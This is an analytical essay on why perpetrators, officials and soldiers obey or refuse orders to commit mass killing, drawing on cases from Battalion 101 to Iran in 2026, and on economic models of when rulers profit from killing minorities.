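The best-known evidence on refusal concerns Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of just under 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs its history from post-war interrogations. In July 1942, the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told the men they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish town. He said older men who did not feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen did.

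More men dropped out once the shooting began, by asking for other work, hiding or deliberately missing their targets. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the killing in one of these ways. The others shot about 1,500 people that day.

Those who refused were insulted by their comrades and given other duties, but suffered nothing worse. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann told his superiors that he would not take part, and Trapp found him other work and later let him transfer home. Browning adds that no defendant in the post-war trials could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Leader Maynard likewise concludes that in mass killings generally, only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed reluctantly under threat of death.

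The SS could be lenient because the refusals didn't stop the killing. Even if 400 of the 500 men had refused at Józefów, the other 100 could have killed everyone by shooting 15 people each. Commanders also made the work easier for those who stayed. Later, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, and the policemen often only had to force people onto trains. The battalion eventually shot at least 38,000 Jews and sent another 45,000 to Treblinka.

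Browning thinks pressure from comrades, deference to authority and concern for their careers led most of the men to kill. A man who stepped out left an unpleasant job to his friends. Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they believed Jews deserved to die. They could have refused safely but didn't, so he sees no need to explain the killings by peer pressure. In *Communal Worlds* (Goldhagen 2009), he complains that dissenters get too much attention compared with the killers' communities.

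Browning and Goldhagen agree that the men could have refused. Goldhagen's explanation implies that soldiers in other countries who don't already hate the victims should refuse much more often, while Browning's implies that most units would do what Battalion 101 did. Browning points out that about a dozen men from Luxembourg served in the battalion and seem to have behaved much like the Germans, though little testimony about them survives.

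Many other perpetrators were not ordinary people. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* reports that the sociologist Michael Mann collected about 1,500 biographies of the killers and found that many had been committed Nazis for years or had earlier careers in violence. His sample probably contains too many leaders and fanatics, because it consists largely of people whom prosecutors pursued after the war.

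Both explanations can also be true of the same man at different times. *Radicalization as cause and consequence of violence in genocides and mass killings* proposes that killing changes people's attitudes, so a policeman who first shoots to avoid looking weak may later convince himself that his victims deserved it. Refusal would then become rarer after the first massacre.

### What Milgram's volunteers refused to do

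Browning drew on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock whenever the man made a mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts, but the results varied widely with the set-up.

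| Version of the experiment | Volunteers who continued to the end |
|---|---|
| Victim in the next room, banging on the wall | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave his instructions by telephone | about 21% |
| Two other participants (actors) refused first | 10% |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer did supporting tasks | about 93% |

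The last row, which matters most for comparing the three roles, shows that most people would take part if someone else pressed the switch. This suggests that organisers refuse less often than killers do. The row above it suggests that refusal spreads when people see others refuse, although at Józefów few followed the dozen men who stepped out in front of the whole battalion.

Later psychologists have questioned whether these volunteers were obeying. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that they continued because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose. The experimenter had four standard replies to people who hesitated, and only the last, which told them they had no choice, was clearly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in the 2000s, everyone who heard that reply refused to go on. The Yale archives also show that many of Milgram's volunteers suspected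 the shocks were fake. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that people will kill on command. They are somewhat better evidence that people will do harmful work for a cause they accept, which fits Leader Maynard's view that even totalitarian regimes have relied on willing subordinates.

### Finding people who won't refuse

According to Hoeffler, the political scientist John Mueller found that leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda had difficulty using regular troops to kill civilians. They recruited thugs instead, in some cases by releasing criminals from prison, and small bands of these men did much of the killing.

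Mueller's account fits Rwanda less well than Bosnia. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found that the median age of everyone the courts convicted, including looters, was 34, which doesn't suggest that gangs of young men carried out most of the genocide. The most active 11% of violent offenders committed 25% of the violent crimes, a much lower concentration than Straus's illustration implies. The court data and Straus's illustration could both be right if a few men with guns and grenades each killed dozens of people in a single attack, because a court might count that as one crime.

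The Soviet secret police selected their executioners more carefully. Petrov (2019), in *Group Picture of Soviet Assassins*, describes an informal "special group" that carried out executions in Moscow for decades and whose membership changed little. Its leaders wanted men who could shoot people almost every day, and some men in the office that supplied most of the group could not. Petrov examined 27 members who served between 1921 and 1941. Almost all had only an elementary education, and several also guarded Stalin. They drank heavily after their shifts, and some went mad.

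During the Terror, Isay Berg, who led a team of executioners in the Moscow region, helped develop a van that killed prisoners with its own exhaust fumes. He told interrogators that without it his men could not have shot so many people.

The Germans also used gas vans in the Soviet Union. The vans spared the killers some of the distress of shooting people, but they killed large groups slowly and still needed crews, who had to remove the bodies. Shooting remained the usual method there, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum.

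### Officials who helped and officials who refused

The people who organise a mass killing are often harder to replace than the people who carry it out, because a government can hire gunmen faster than it can replace the officials who know where everyone lives. Early scholars of genocide therefore thought mass killing required an efficient bureaucracy, while later ones saw good administration as an obstacle to it. Uzonyi (2020), in *Bureaucratic quality and the severity of genocide and politicide*, tested these views on campaigns already under way and found that stronger bureaucracies made the killing more severe. The result did not depend on the German case and also held for recent killings in less developed countries.

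Uzonyi's result doesn't rule out the later view, because it concerns only how deadly the killing becomes once it starts. A professional civil service might make a government less likely to start killing, by giving it other ways to deal with opponents, and still make any killing that does start deadlier. But the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that competent officials will quietly sabotage a massacre that is under way.

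During the Great Terror, the NKVD's Order 00447 of July 1937 gave each region a quota of people to shoot and a quota to send to the camps. Instead of sabotaging the order, regional party and police officials kept asking Moscow for larger quotas, and the number to be shot eventually rose fivefold, according to The Dmitriev Affair. The order led to 387,000 executions. Officials may have feared arrest if they seemed too lenient, so their requests don't prove that they wanted more people dead.

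The Holocaust offers a better comparison, because the same German government wanted to kill the Jews of many countries and received different amounts of help in each. Helen Fein's *Accounting for Genocide* (1979) compared these countries and found that fewer Jews died where national governments and churches refused to cooperate, and more died where the SS had direct control and antisemitic movements had been strong before the war.

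In the Netherlands, civil servants registered the Jewish population for the Germans, and Dutch policemen later helped with the round-ups. About three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews were murdered. In Denmark, a German official leaked the date of the arrests planned for October 1943. The Danish police did not help the Germans, and fishermen and other volunteers took about 7,200 Jews to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500, and most of those survived the war.

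The Danes had several advantages besides their willingness to help. They had to hide fewer than 8,000 people, neutral Sweden was a short boat trip away, and the arrests came when Germany was already losing the war. Some German officials in Denmark were also reluctant to endanger the country's cooperation, including its food exports. The Dutch had no nearby neutral country, and the Germans had put a Nazi civil administration in charge of them. If the Dutch had acted as the Danes did, they would have saved more people, but still a far smaller proportion than the Danes saved.

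Bulgaria is the clearest case of officials refusing, because its government had already agreed to the deportations. In March 1943 it was preparing to hand over Jews from within the country's pre-war borders. Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, and several colleagues confronted the interior minister, who suspended the order. Peshev then persuaded 42 other members of the governing majority to sign a protest. He lost his post, but the government never carried out the deportations, and nearly all of the roughly 48,000 Jews in pre-war Bulgaria survived. The statistics on veto players leave out cases much like this one.

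In the same month, Bulgarian soldiers and police rounded up more than 11,000 Jews in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria occupied and handed them over to the Germans. Almost all of them died at Treblinka. They did not have Bulgarian citizenship, and no comparable protest in Sofia came in time to save them. Bulgarian officials could evidently refuse, but they did so mainly for people they regarded as their own.

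### Neighbours and public protest

Comparisons within a country give a better idea of what neighbours can do, because everyone faces the same occupier. Robert Braun's *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016) used records covering 93% of Dutch Jews to see who had avoided deportation. Jews were more likely to escape if they lived near a church of the local religious minority (a Catholic church in a Protestant area, or a Protestant church in a Catholic one). Because this was true of both denominations, it is unlikely that the difference arose from one being kinder than the other. Braun thinks that minorities sympathised more with other threatened groups, and that their close, isolated communities could hide people without informers finding out.

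In about 9% of the Rwandan villages Rogall studied, where many Hutu and Tutsi had married each other, people seem to have opposed the militias, which had to force them to take part. The militias needed little coercion in the other villages. Resistance could protect individuals, but it was too limited to stop the genocide.

Germany's attempt to incite people to kill their Jewish neighbours had mixed results. In June 1941, Reinhard Heydrich, who commanded the Einsatzgruppen, told them to encourage local people to attack Jews and to leave no trace of German involvement. The squads instigated nearly 40 pogroms in Lithuania, which killed about 10,000 people. Holocaust Denial on Trial reports that when local enthusiasm faded, the squads organised Lithuanians into formal units under German supervision. Many neighbours who stopped attacking Jews still did nothing to protect them, and the units continued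 the killing.

Open protest was rarer than hiding people. In February 1941, workers in Amsterdam went on strike against the persecution of Jews, but the Germans crushed the strike within days and began mass deportations the following year.

A protest in Germany itself seems to have achieved more. Under the T4 programme, doctors selected disabled patients from forms that their institutions had filled in, and buses took them to gassing centres. The staff had killed about 70,000 people by August 1941, and many relatives had worked out what was happening. On 3 August, Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon that people copied and passed around the country. Three weeks later, Hitler ordered an end to the gassings. The victims came from German families of every class and region, so he had reason to worry about wartime morale.

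The programme had also reached its original target of about 70,000 deaths, so the protests may not have been the only reason Hitler stopped it. The killing of disabled children continued, and hospital staff went on killing adults with drugs and starvation, which attracted less attention than the buses and smoking chimneys had. By the end of the war, the death toll had passed 200,000. About a hundred of the T4 staff went to occupied Poland, where they helped build and run Treblinka and two other death camps.

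## When do soldiers and officials stop obeying?

A commander can usually replace one policeman who refuses to shoot. A ruler is in much greater danger when so many people stop obeying at once that nobody is left to punish or replace them. Some may refuse a particular order, openly or by evasion. Others defect, meaning they stop serving the ruler altogether, by standing aside or changing sides.

Étienne de La Boétie, a 16th-century French writer, argued in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant would fall if people stopped serving him. He thought tyrants prevented this through a chain of favours, in which half a dozen favourites kept six hundred people in their pay, and those six hundred kept six thousand. David Hume similarly argued in 1741 that governments rest on opinion, because the governed always have more force than their governors. But he added that a Roman emperor could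 drive his unarmed subjects like animals, as long as his guards followed him willingly.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed this idea into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's money, information and power to punish all come from other people's work, so those people can take them away by refusing to do that work. One of his examples was the Kapp Putsch of 1920, when right-wing troops seized Berlin. The putsch collapsed within days, as workers went on strike, civil servants wouldn't carry out the new government's orders, and the central bank wouldn't release money to it.

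Sharp's theory works less well when a ruler doesn't need the people he wants to kill. Jews in occupied Poland could not have saved themselves by going on strike. The peace researcher Johan Galtung concluded that such victims need help from people the ruler does depend on, and in a massacre those are mainly the soldiers and police.

### An officer's calculation

Soldiers may refuse an order because they think it is wrong, or because they expect the government to fall and don't want to have killed for it when its successors take over. The following example shows how the second motive works, using invented numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for an officer.

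| | Regime survives | Regime falls |
|---|---|---|
| Officer obeys | 1 | −3 |
| Officer refuses | 0 | 0 |

If the regime's chance of survival is p, obeying is worth p − 3(1 − p) on average, or 4p − 3. The officer obeys only if this is above zero, which means he must think the regime has more than a 75% chance of surviving.

Regimes usually punish refusal, which makes officers more willing to obey a regime that may fall. If an officer who refuses loses 2 when the regime survives, he will obey whenever he puts its chances of survival above 50%. If he loses 8, he will obey whenever he puts them above 25%. But threats of punishment lose force as the regime weakens, because a government that falls can't carry them out.

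The regime's survival depends in turn on how many officers obey. Suppose 100 officers face the choices in the table, and the regime's chance of survival equals the share of them who obey. An officer who expects 80 to obey will obey too, while one who expects only 70 will refuse. If they all have the same expectation, either everyone obeys or nobody does, and a rumour could be enough to decide which.

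Real officers differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose that in a group of ten, one refuses on grounds of conscience, so 90% obey and the chance of survival is 90%. The second obeys only if that chance is above 90%, so he refuses too. The third needs more than 80%, the fourth more than 70%, and so on until all ten have refused. If the second officer instead needs only 85%, he and the other eight obey, and only the first refuses. The two groups would look almost identical from the outside. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same kind of example in 1978 to explain why some riots spread and others don't.

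In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (2018), Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu present a formal model in which repression becomes a coordination problem among the ruler's agents once dissent is strong enough to threaten the regime. A leader who expects agents to disobey is then less likely to order repression. An essay republished by Brewminate (2026) similarly argues that mutinies depend less on soldiers' grievances than on whether the rebels can make success look inevitable.

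Doubt about a regime's survival protects crowds that might bring it down much better than it protects a small or unarmed minority. This restraint was weakest in most of the killings described in the previous section. The Jews of Józefów, for example, posed no threat to the German government, so the men of Battalion 101 had no reason to think that refusing would put them on the winning side.

### Uprisings that met with mass killing

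Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth writes in *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (Dawson College, 2017) that defections by security forces greatly increased a nonviolent campaign's chances of success.

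The link between defection and success doesn't show that defection causes success. If officers defect when they expect a regime to fall, defections will be common in successful campaigns even where the regime would have fallen without them. The data also leave out movements that were still too small to be counted when governments crushed them.

*Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) covers 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013 and records whether government forces, or others under government direction, intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians.

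| Type of uprising | Uprisings | With mass killing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly nonviolent | 173 | 40 | 23% |
| Violent | 135 | 92 | 68% |

The risk of mass killing was almost three times as high in violent uprisings as in nonviolent ones, and the odds were about seven times as high. Where a nonviolent movement won defections from the armed forces, the odds were up to 88% lower. Cutting the odds by 88% would lower a risk of 23% to about 3.5%.

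Mass killing was nearly 25 times as likely when only the opposition had material support from a foreign state, whether or not the campaign was violent. This figure is presumably an odds ratio, since a 23% risk can't rise 25-fold. Foreign backing may make a movement look more threatening, but foreign states may also be more likely to back the opposition in conflicts that are already severe.

Similar doubts apply to the comparison between violent and nonviolent uprisings. People may choose peaceful protest where they expect the government to tolerate it. Perkoski and Chenoweth controlled for regime type, discrimination and past killing, but acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A massacre can also turn a peaceful movement into an armed one, which then counts as violent.

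Nonviolent campaigns also end about three times as quickly as violent ones, which gives governments less time to kill 1,000 people. If a nonviolent campaign with a 23% risk lasted three times as long at the same risk per month, its total risk would be 1 − 0.77³, or about 54%. The shorter duration could account for much of the gap in the raw rates. Nonviolence might still reduce the risk, if it makes campaigns shorter.

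Perkoski and Chenoweth also fitted their models to uprisings from 1970 to 1999 and used them to predict mass killings from 2000 to 2013. Knowing whether there had been a mass killing in the previous five years improved the predictions most. They suggest that a ruler whose troops have already killed civilians is less unsure whether they will do it again. The officers' incentives may also have changed. An officer who took part in the first massacre could face prison if the regime falls, even if he refuses to join the next one. In the table of payoffs, his payoff for refusing under a regime that falls drops from 0 to −3, which makes obeying the better choice however weak the regime looks. This supports Perkoski and Chenoweth's proposal that foreign governments offer exile to officers who defect.

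Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since Chenoweth and Stephan's original study. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010, when the rate for violent campaigns was 8%. Nonviolent movements also shrank, from an average peak of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Smaller crowds give soldiers less reason to expect the regime to fall and are less likely to include a soldier's relatives. Chenoweth thinks governments have also learned how to divide movements and provoke them into violence.

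### Which forces defect?

The political scientist Zoltan Barany argues in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) that conscripts are less reliable than volunteers when ordered to suppress protests. They come from the same towns as the protesters and will soon go back to civilian life, so they have little to gain from the regime's survival. But conscripts rarely command anything, so a ruler can keep them in barracks and send units of career soldiers instead.

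Sharing the ruler's ethnicity can also keep soldiers loyal. In Bahrain in 2011, the largely Sunni and partly foreign security forces stayed loyal to the Sunni monarchy against mostly Shia protesters. Theodore McLauchlin's *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) argues that favouring one group makes soldiers from other groups more likely to leave. A ruler can avoid this by recruiting only from his own group, if it is large enough to fill an army.

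Serbia shows that whether troops fire on a crowd can depend as much on who is in it as on the character of the troops. Slobodan Milošević's forces killed large numbers of civilians from other ethnic groups in the wars of the 1990s. But in October 2000, when several hundred thousand people gathered in Belgrade after he refused to accept an election defeat, police and soldiers disobeyed orders to fire. According to Perkoski and Chenoweth, many said they disobeyed because the protesters were fellow citizens who posed little threat. Otpor, the student movement behind the protests, had worked for years to win over the police.

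Rulers also divide their forces to prevent coups, and the number of forces affects the likelihood of defection. Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better*, examined nonviolent uprisings between 1975 and 2006 and found that defection was least likely where a country had about two "effective" armed organisations, and more likely where it had a single dominant force or many rival ones.

Studies of this kind usually calculate the effective number by squaring each force's share of total personnel, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the result. Two equal forces count as 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2. An army with 90% of the personnel and a guard with 10% count as only 1.2, because the guard is too small to stop the army. At the high end of the scale, Lutscher argues, counterbalancing works less well as the number of effective forces grows, so some forces take the chance to join the protesters.

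Other research partly supports this pattern. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found more defection under rulers who had used a broad set of measures against coups. A study summarised in Peace Science Digest found that dividing forces into specialised organisations made defection less likely. For an average country, moving from minimal to moderate division lowered the likelihood from 76% to 14%. This fits the first half of Lutscher's curve, but the study found no rise in defection at higher levels of division. It may have measured something different from Lutscher's study, because it covered violent as well as nonviolent campaigns and counted only divisions made for specialisation.

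### Moscow, Tunis and Cairo

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and some tank crews sided with them. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, were unwilling to storm the building. The defence minister withdrew the troops on the third day, after three protesters had died.

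Much of the evidence about who refused comes from officers who spoke after the coup had failed, when they had strong reason to say they had opposed it. The coup's leaders had also been hesitant, but the coordination model predicts hesitation when commanders are waiting to see what others do.

Tunisia's army is famous for refusing to fire on protesters in January 2011, but later accounts dispute whether President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ordered it to shoot. The police had already killed many of the 300 or more people who died in the uprising. The army was small and Ben Ali had favoured the police, so its generals had little to lose when he fled.

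In Egypt, at least 846 people died in the uprising that began in January 2011, most of them killed by police. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and eleven days later it removed President Hosni Mubarak. Erica Chenoweth later questioned whether the military had defected to a popular movement, as it had appeared to do. The generals had kept their power and got rid of a president whose son might have succeeded him.

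Two years later, the same military overthrew Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi. On 14 August 2013, security forces cleared a camp of his supporters in Rabaa Square, killing at least 817 people, according to Human Rights Watch. The army's restraint in 2011 evidently did not come from a general unwillingness to see protesters killed.

### Beijing and Syria

On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, received a spoken order to prepare his troops to enforce martial law in Beijing. He refused to lead them. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison, and video of his secret 1990 trial appeared online in late 2025. In the video, he recalls warning his superiors that whoever carried out the order could go down in history as a hero or a criminal. He seems to have been considering who would win as well as what was right.

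Xu's refusal did not spread. When the first troops tried to enter the city two days later, crowds blocked their trucks and argued with them until they withdrew. The leadership then kept soldiers away from the protesters for two weeks, gave them political lectures and brought in units from many parts of the country. A commander who hesitated on 3 June knew that other armies were advancing. Troops of the 38th Army, under a new commander, killed many people on the main road from the west. The commander of the 28th Army let his column stop in front of a crowd, and his superiors later demoted him. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to a few thousand.

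In Syria, many more soldiers left, but the killing continued. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, large numbers of lower-ranking soldiers joined the opposition or fled the country after 2011, while the top commanders stayed loyal. Many of those commanders were Alawites, like President Bashar al-Assad, and could expect revenge if he fell. In Yemen, by contrast, whole units defected together, which hastened the government's collapse.

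Perkoski and Chenoweth report 2,019 deaths in Syria between March and August 2011, while the opposition was still mainly peaceful, then up to 3,144 over the next five months and 8,195 in the first half of 2012. By then, deserters had helped turn the uprising into a civil war. The Syrian case complicates the finding that defections lowered the odds of mass killing by up to 88%, because that finding applies only to movements that remained nonviolent. When defectors take up arms, the uprising may be classified as violent, and the estimate then excludes the deaths that follow.

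Assad's army held together for more than 13 years, then collapsed in 11 days in late 2024. As rebels advanced from the north-west, soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. Russia and Iran, which had rescued Assad before, did little to help him this time. Once soldiers expected the regime to fall, they had no reason to keep defending it after others had left.

### Iran in January 2026

Protests over Iran's collapsing economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet and telephones. The next day, its National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). Witnesses told the mission that the forces fired on crowds with rifles, shotguns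 and heavy machine guns.

The number of deaths is still disputed. The government's figure is 3,117, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the United States, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by 15 February and was reviewing another 11,744. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) collects other estimates made during the blackout. Iran International, an opposition-leaning broadcaster in London, raised its estimate from at least 2,000 deaths on 10 January to at least 12,000 on 13 January and 36,500 on 25 January.

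| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 |
| Iranian official speaking anonymously to Reuters | At least 5,000 |
| HRANA, confirmed | 7,015 |
| HRANA, confirmed and under review | 18,759 |
| Iran International, 13 January | At least 12,000 |
| Iran International, 25 January | 36,500 |

Even the lowest figure, which includes some security personnel, is well above Perkoski and Chenoweth's threshold of 1,000. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission later concluded that the killings took place on a massive scale in every province and that the government committed crimes against humanity.

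The Media Line reported that the main killers were the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, and its volunteer militia, the Basij. Amnesty International found that police units and plain-clothes agents also took part. Officials told The Telegraph that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was in closer contact with the IRGC than with the army or police because he saw almost no risk that it would defect. An Iraqi source told CNN that nearly 5,000 militiamen had crossed into Iran from Iraq. These men would have had fewer ties to the protesters than Iranian forces had.

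By common estimates, Iran's regular army has about 350,000 soldiers and the IRGC about 190,000. That gives an effective number of forces of about 1.8, close to the point where Lutscher found defection least likely, though this count leaves out the police and the Basij.

Some people did refuse. A Kurdish human rights group reported that the authorities had arrested dozens of security officers in the western city of Kermanshah for not firing on protesters, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat*. An IRGC member told The Media Line through an intermediary that he had stopped reporting for duty on 8 January, citing severe depression. Outsiders can't easily check these isolated reports, and many quiet refusals may have gone unrecorded. But no large unit is known to have changed sides.

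The IRGC's intelligence branch was worried enough to warn that it would put on trial any soldier guilty of "defiance, desertion, or disobedience", but it then deleted the warning from its statement. FDD's Long War Journal (2026), published by a Washington think tank hostile to the Iranian government, suggests that officials feared causing a panic. Soldiers can also infer from a public threat against deserters that others may be deserting, which a regime in this position needs to hide. The communications blackout may have helped the regime by keeping soldiers in one city from learning that others had refused elsewhere.

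The crackdown ended the protests within days. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, recorded 116 protests in its update of 9 January and none on 14 January. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began air strikes that killed Khamenei and the IRGC's commander. Any officers waiting for a sign that the regime was finished might have seen one in the strikes, but a foreign attack also gave them a reason to stay together. By October, according to Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), the government had withstood months of strikes, and its security forces were still hunting down people who had protested in January.

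## Does a ruler who needs people's work and taxes kill fewer of them?

A government loses revenue when it kills the farmers, factory workers and shopkeepers whose taxes pay its soldiers. A ruler who understands this has a reason not to order a massacre, even if his soldiers would obey.

A ruler has less reason to spare people for their work and taxes when the money comes from resource rents, the income from oil, gas or minerals beyond the cost of extraction. A few thousand engineers, many of them foreign, can keep an oilfield running while the rest of the country goes hungry.

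### What a group produces and what it can claim

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) turns this idea into a formal model. In the model, one group holds power and must share the country's income with another. If it kills the other group, it no longer has to share with them, but it loses what they would have produced. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where rents are large, labour produces little, society is polarised, and institutions limit how unequally the rulers can divide the rents.

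For example, in an invented country of 100 people, each person produces 1 unit of income a year and rents add another 20, for a total of 120. A minority of 40 people has a claim to a third of all income, so it gets 40 and the ruling group keeps 80. If the ruling group killed the whole minority, its own 60 members would still produce 60 and the rents would still be 20, so it would again have 80. Any cost of killing would therefore make it unprofitable.

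| Rents | Output per person | Minority produces | Minority can claim | Ruling group keeps in peace | Ruling group keeps after killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 | 1 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 260 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 26 |

Setting aside the costs of the killing itself, rulers gain from killing a minority whenever it can claim more than it produces. Higher rents increase what the minority can claim but not what it produces. Lower output per person reduces both, but production falls by more because part of the claim is on rents. The minority's work also stops protecting it if the rulers can get that work elsewhere, such as from imported labourers or AI systems.

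With these shares, killing breaks even when rents are 20 times what one person produces. In the last two rows, rents are 200 times what one person produces, and killing raises the ruling group's income by 30% in both. A poor country with modest rents can therefore be in as much danger as a richer one with much larger rents, if killing also costs the ruling group less there.

The majority also gains more per person from killing a larger minority. Suppose 100 people have an equal claim on all income, and rents are 20. Killing a minority of 5 would free 1 unit of rents for the other 95, or about 0.01 each. Killing a minority of 40 would free 8 units for the other 60, or about 0.13 each. Although a large minority is harder to defeat, the danger should be greatest where two big groups face each other.

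Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2008), in *Discrete Polarisation with an Application to the Determinants of Genocides*, studied a measure of polarisation between groups. The score is calculated by multiplying the square of each group's share of the population by everyone else's share. The results are then added together and multiplied by 4. Two equal groups score 1, a 60–40 split scores 0.96, a 95–5 split scores 0.19 and ten equal groups score 0.36. According to Hoeffler, countries with higher scores had a higher risk of genocide in all of the paper's regressions.

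The example of the invented country leaves out a good deal. Its minority can't fight back, whereas in the full model the outbreak of war, its intensity and the decision to kill all depend on each other, as Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) explain in a working paper with the same title. The example also covers only one year. If a massacre caused a loss of 100, one year's gain of 60 would not make up for it, but two years' gains would.

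The example also assumes that output falls in proportion to the number of workers. Where farmland is crowded, survivors can take over the dead people's land and each produce more. If the 60 survivors in the first country could produce 70 instead of 60, the ruling group would have 90 after the killing instead of 80. The example also treats the ruling group as a single person who cares only about income. Real leaders may keep the gains for themselves, and they may kill out of fear or hatred even when it makes them poorer.

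### When fair shares make killing pay

In the model, a rule forcing a ruler to share income can give him more reason to kill. The table shows what the ruling group would gain by killing the minority, depending on the share of income the law guarantees the minority. Each person again produces 1.

| Minority's share of all income | Gain from killing, rents of 20 | Gain from killing, rents of 200 |
|---|---|---|
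| One quarter | −10 | 35 |
| One third | 0 | 60 |
| One half | 20 | 110 |

When the minority gets a quarter of the income and rents are low, it produces 40 and receives 30, so the ruling group profits from keeping it alive. Exploitation protects the minority in this example, because a fairer split would remove that profit. If the minority received 40% of the income, its share of the population, it would get back everything it produced plus 40% of the rents. The ruling group would then gain from killing it wherever there were any rents.

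In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (2016), the same three economists apply this to foreign intervention. They argue that judging a minimum standard for the treatment of defeated minorities, or a threat to intervene if killing passes some limit, requires looking at the country's economy and social divisions. The table suggests why, since raising the guaranteed share from a quarter to a third still leaves no profit in killing when rents are 20 but nearly doubles the profit when rents are 200.

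One objection is that a ruler willing to commit murder could also break the sharing rule. He would profit more if he stopped paying the minority and kept its labour than if he killed it. The result therefore holds only if someone can enforce the sharing rule but cannot stop the killing. Courts that can make a government share its oil income can usually also protect people from that government, and Gates and Aydin found less killing where rulers faced more constraints.

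The danger seems more realistic where foreigners impose a settlement they can't defend. Under the 1993 Arusha peace agreement, Rwanda's government had to give Tutsi-led rebels half of the officers' posts and 40% of the soldiers' places in a merged army, as well as seats in the cabinet. The hardliners who began the genocide eight months later stood to lose power and jobs under the agreement, and the UN peacekeepers sent to help implement the agreement lacked the numbers and authority to stop the killing. But the hardliners also feared losing the war, and Rwanda had little mineral wealth to share. The agreement may have given them a motive even if the economic calculation in the model wasn't the main one.

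### Oil, diamonds and timber

Esteban and colleagues used the Task Force's list of genocides and politicides to test the model on countries between 1960 and 2007, and then tested it on ethnic groups within countries. Mass killing was more likely in countries with high oil income and in those that produced diamonds, while the level of democracy had no robust effect. In a draft of the article, the predicted risk in a given year was 3.3% for a country without oil and 5.9% for one where oil was worth 75% of GDP.

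Very few countries get 75% of their GDP from oil. If the risk rises in roughly a straight line, a country where oil is worth 15% of GDP would have a risk of about 3.8%, only half a percentage point above the 3.3% for a country with no oil. Even 3.3% looks high next to the Early Warning Project's estimate that a new mass killing begins in 1.4% of countries each year. This is probably because the regressions count every year of a continuing killing, while the Early Warning Project counts only the first.

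The draft also reports that timber, which takes many workers to produce, had no effect. The comparison is useful because timber and oil both bring in export income, but the model predicts that only income produced without much labour is dangerous. However, timber is worth much less than oil in most countries that export it, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

Higher national income was associated with a lower risk, as the model predicts if richer countries have more productive workers. Hoeffler suggests this could also be because richer states can afford disciplined soldiers who don't live by looting, and because they tend to have better courts. The pattern also depends on the data. Butcher and colleagues found no clear association between income and killing on the Task Force's list. Easterly and colleagues, whose data go back to 1820, found that massacres were most likely at intermediate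 levels of income, but when they left out the nineteenth century, the risk fell as income rose.

The results for ethnic groups suggest a different motive. Groups were more likely to become victims if their home region produced oil or diamonds, and also if it had good soil. The soil result fits poorly with the idea that valuable workers are safer, because people on fertile land should produce more, and a ruler would lose more by killing them. It is easier to explain if the killers wanted the land and could farm it themselves.

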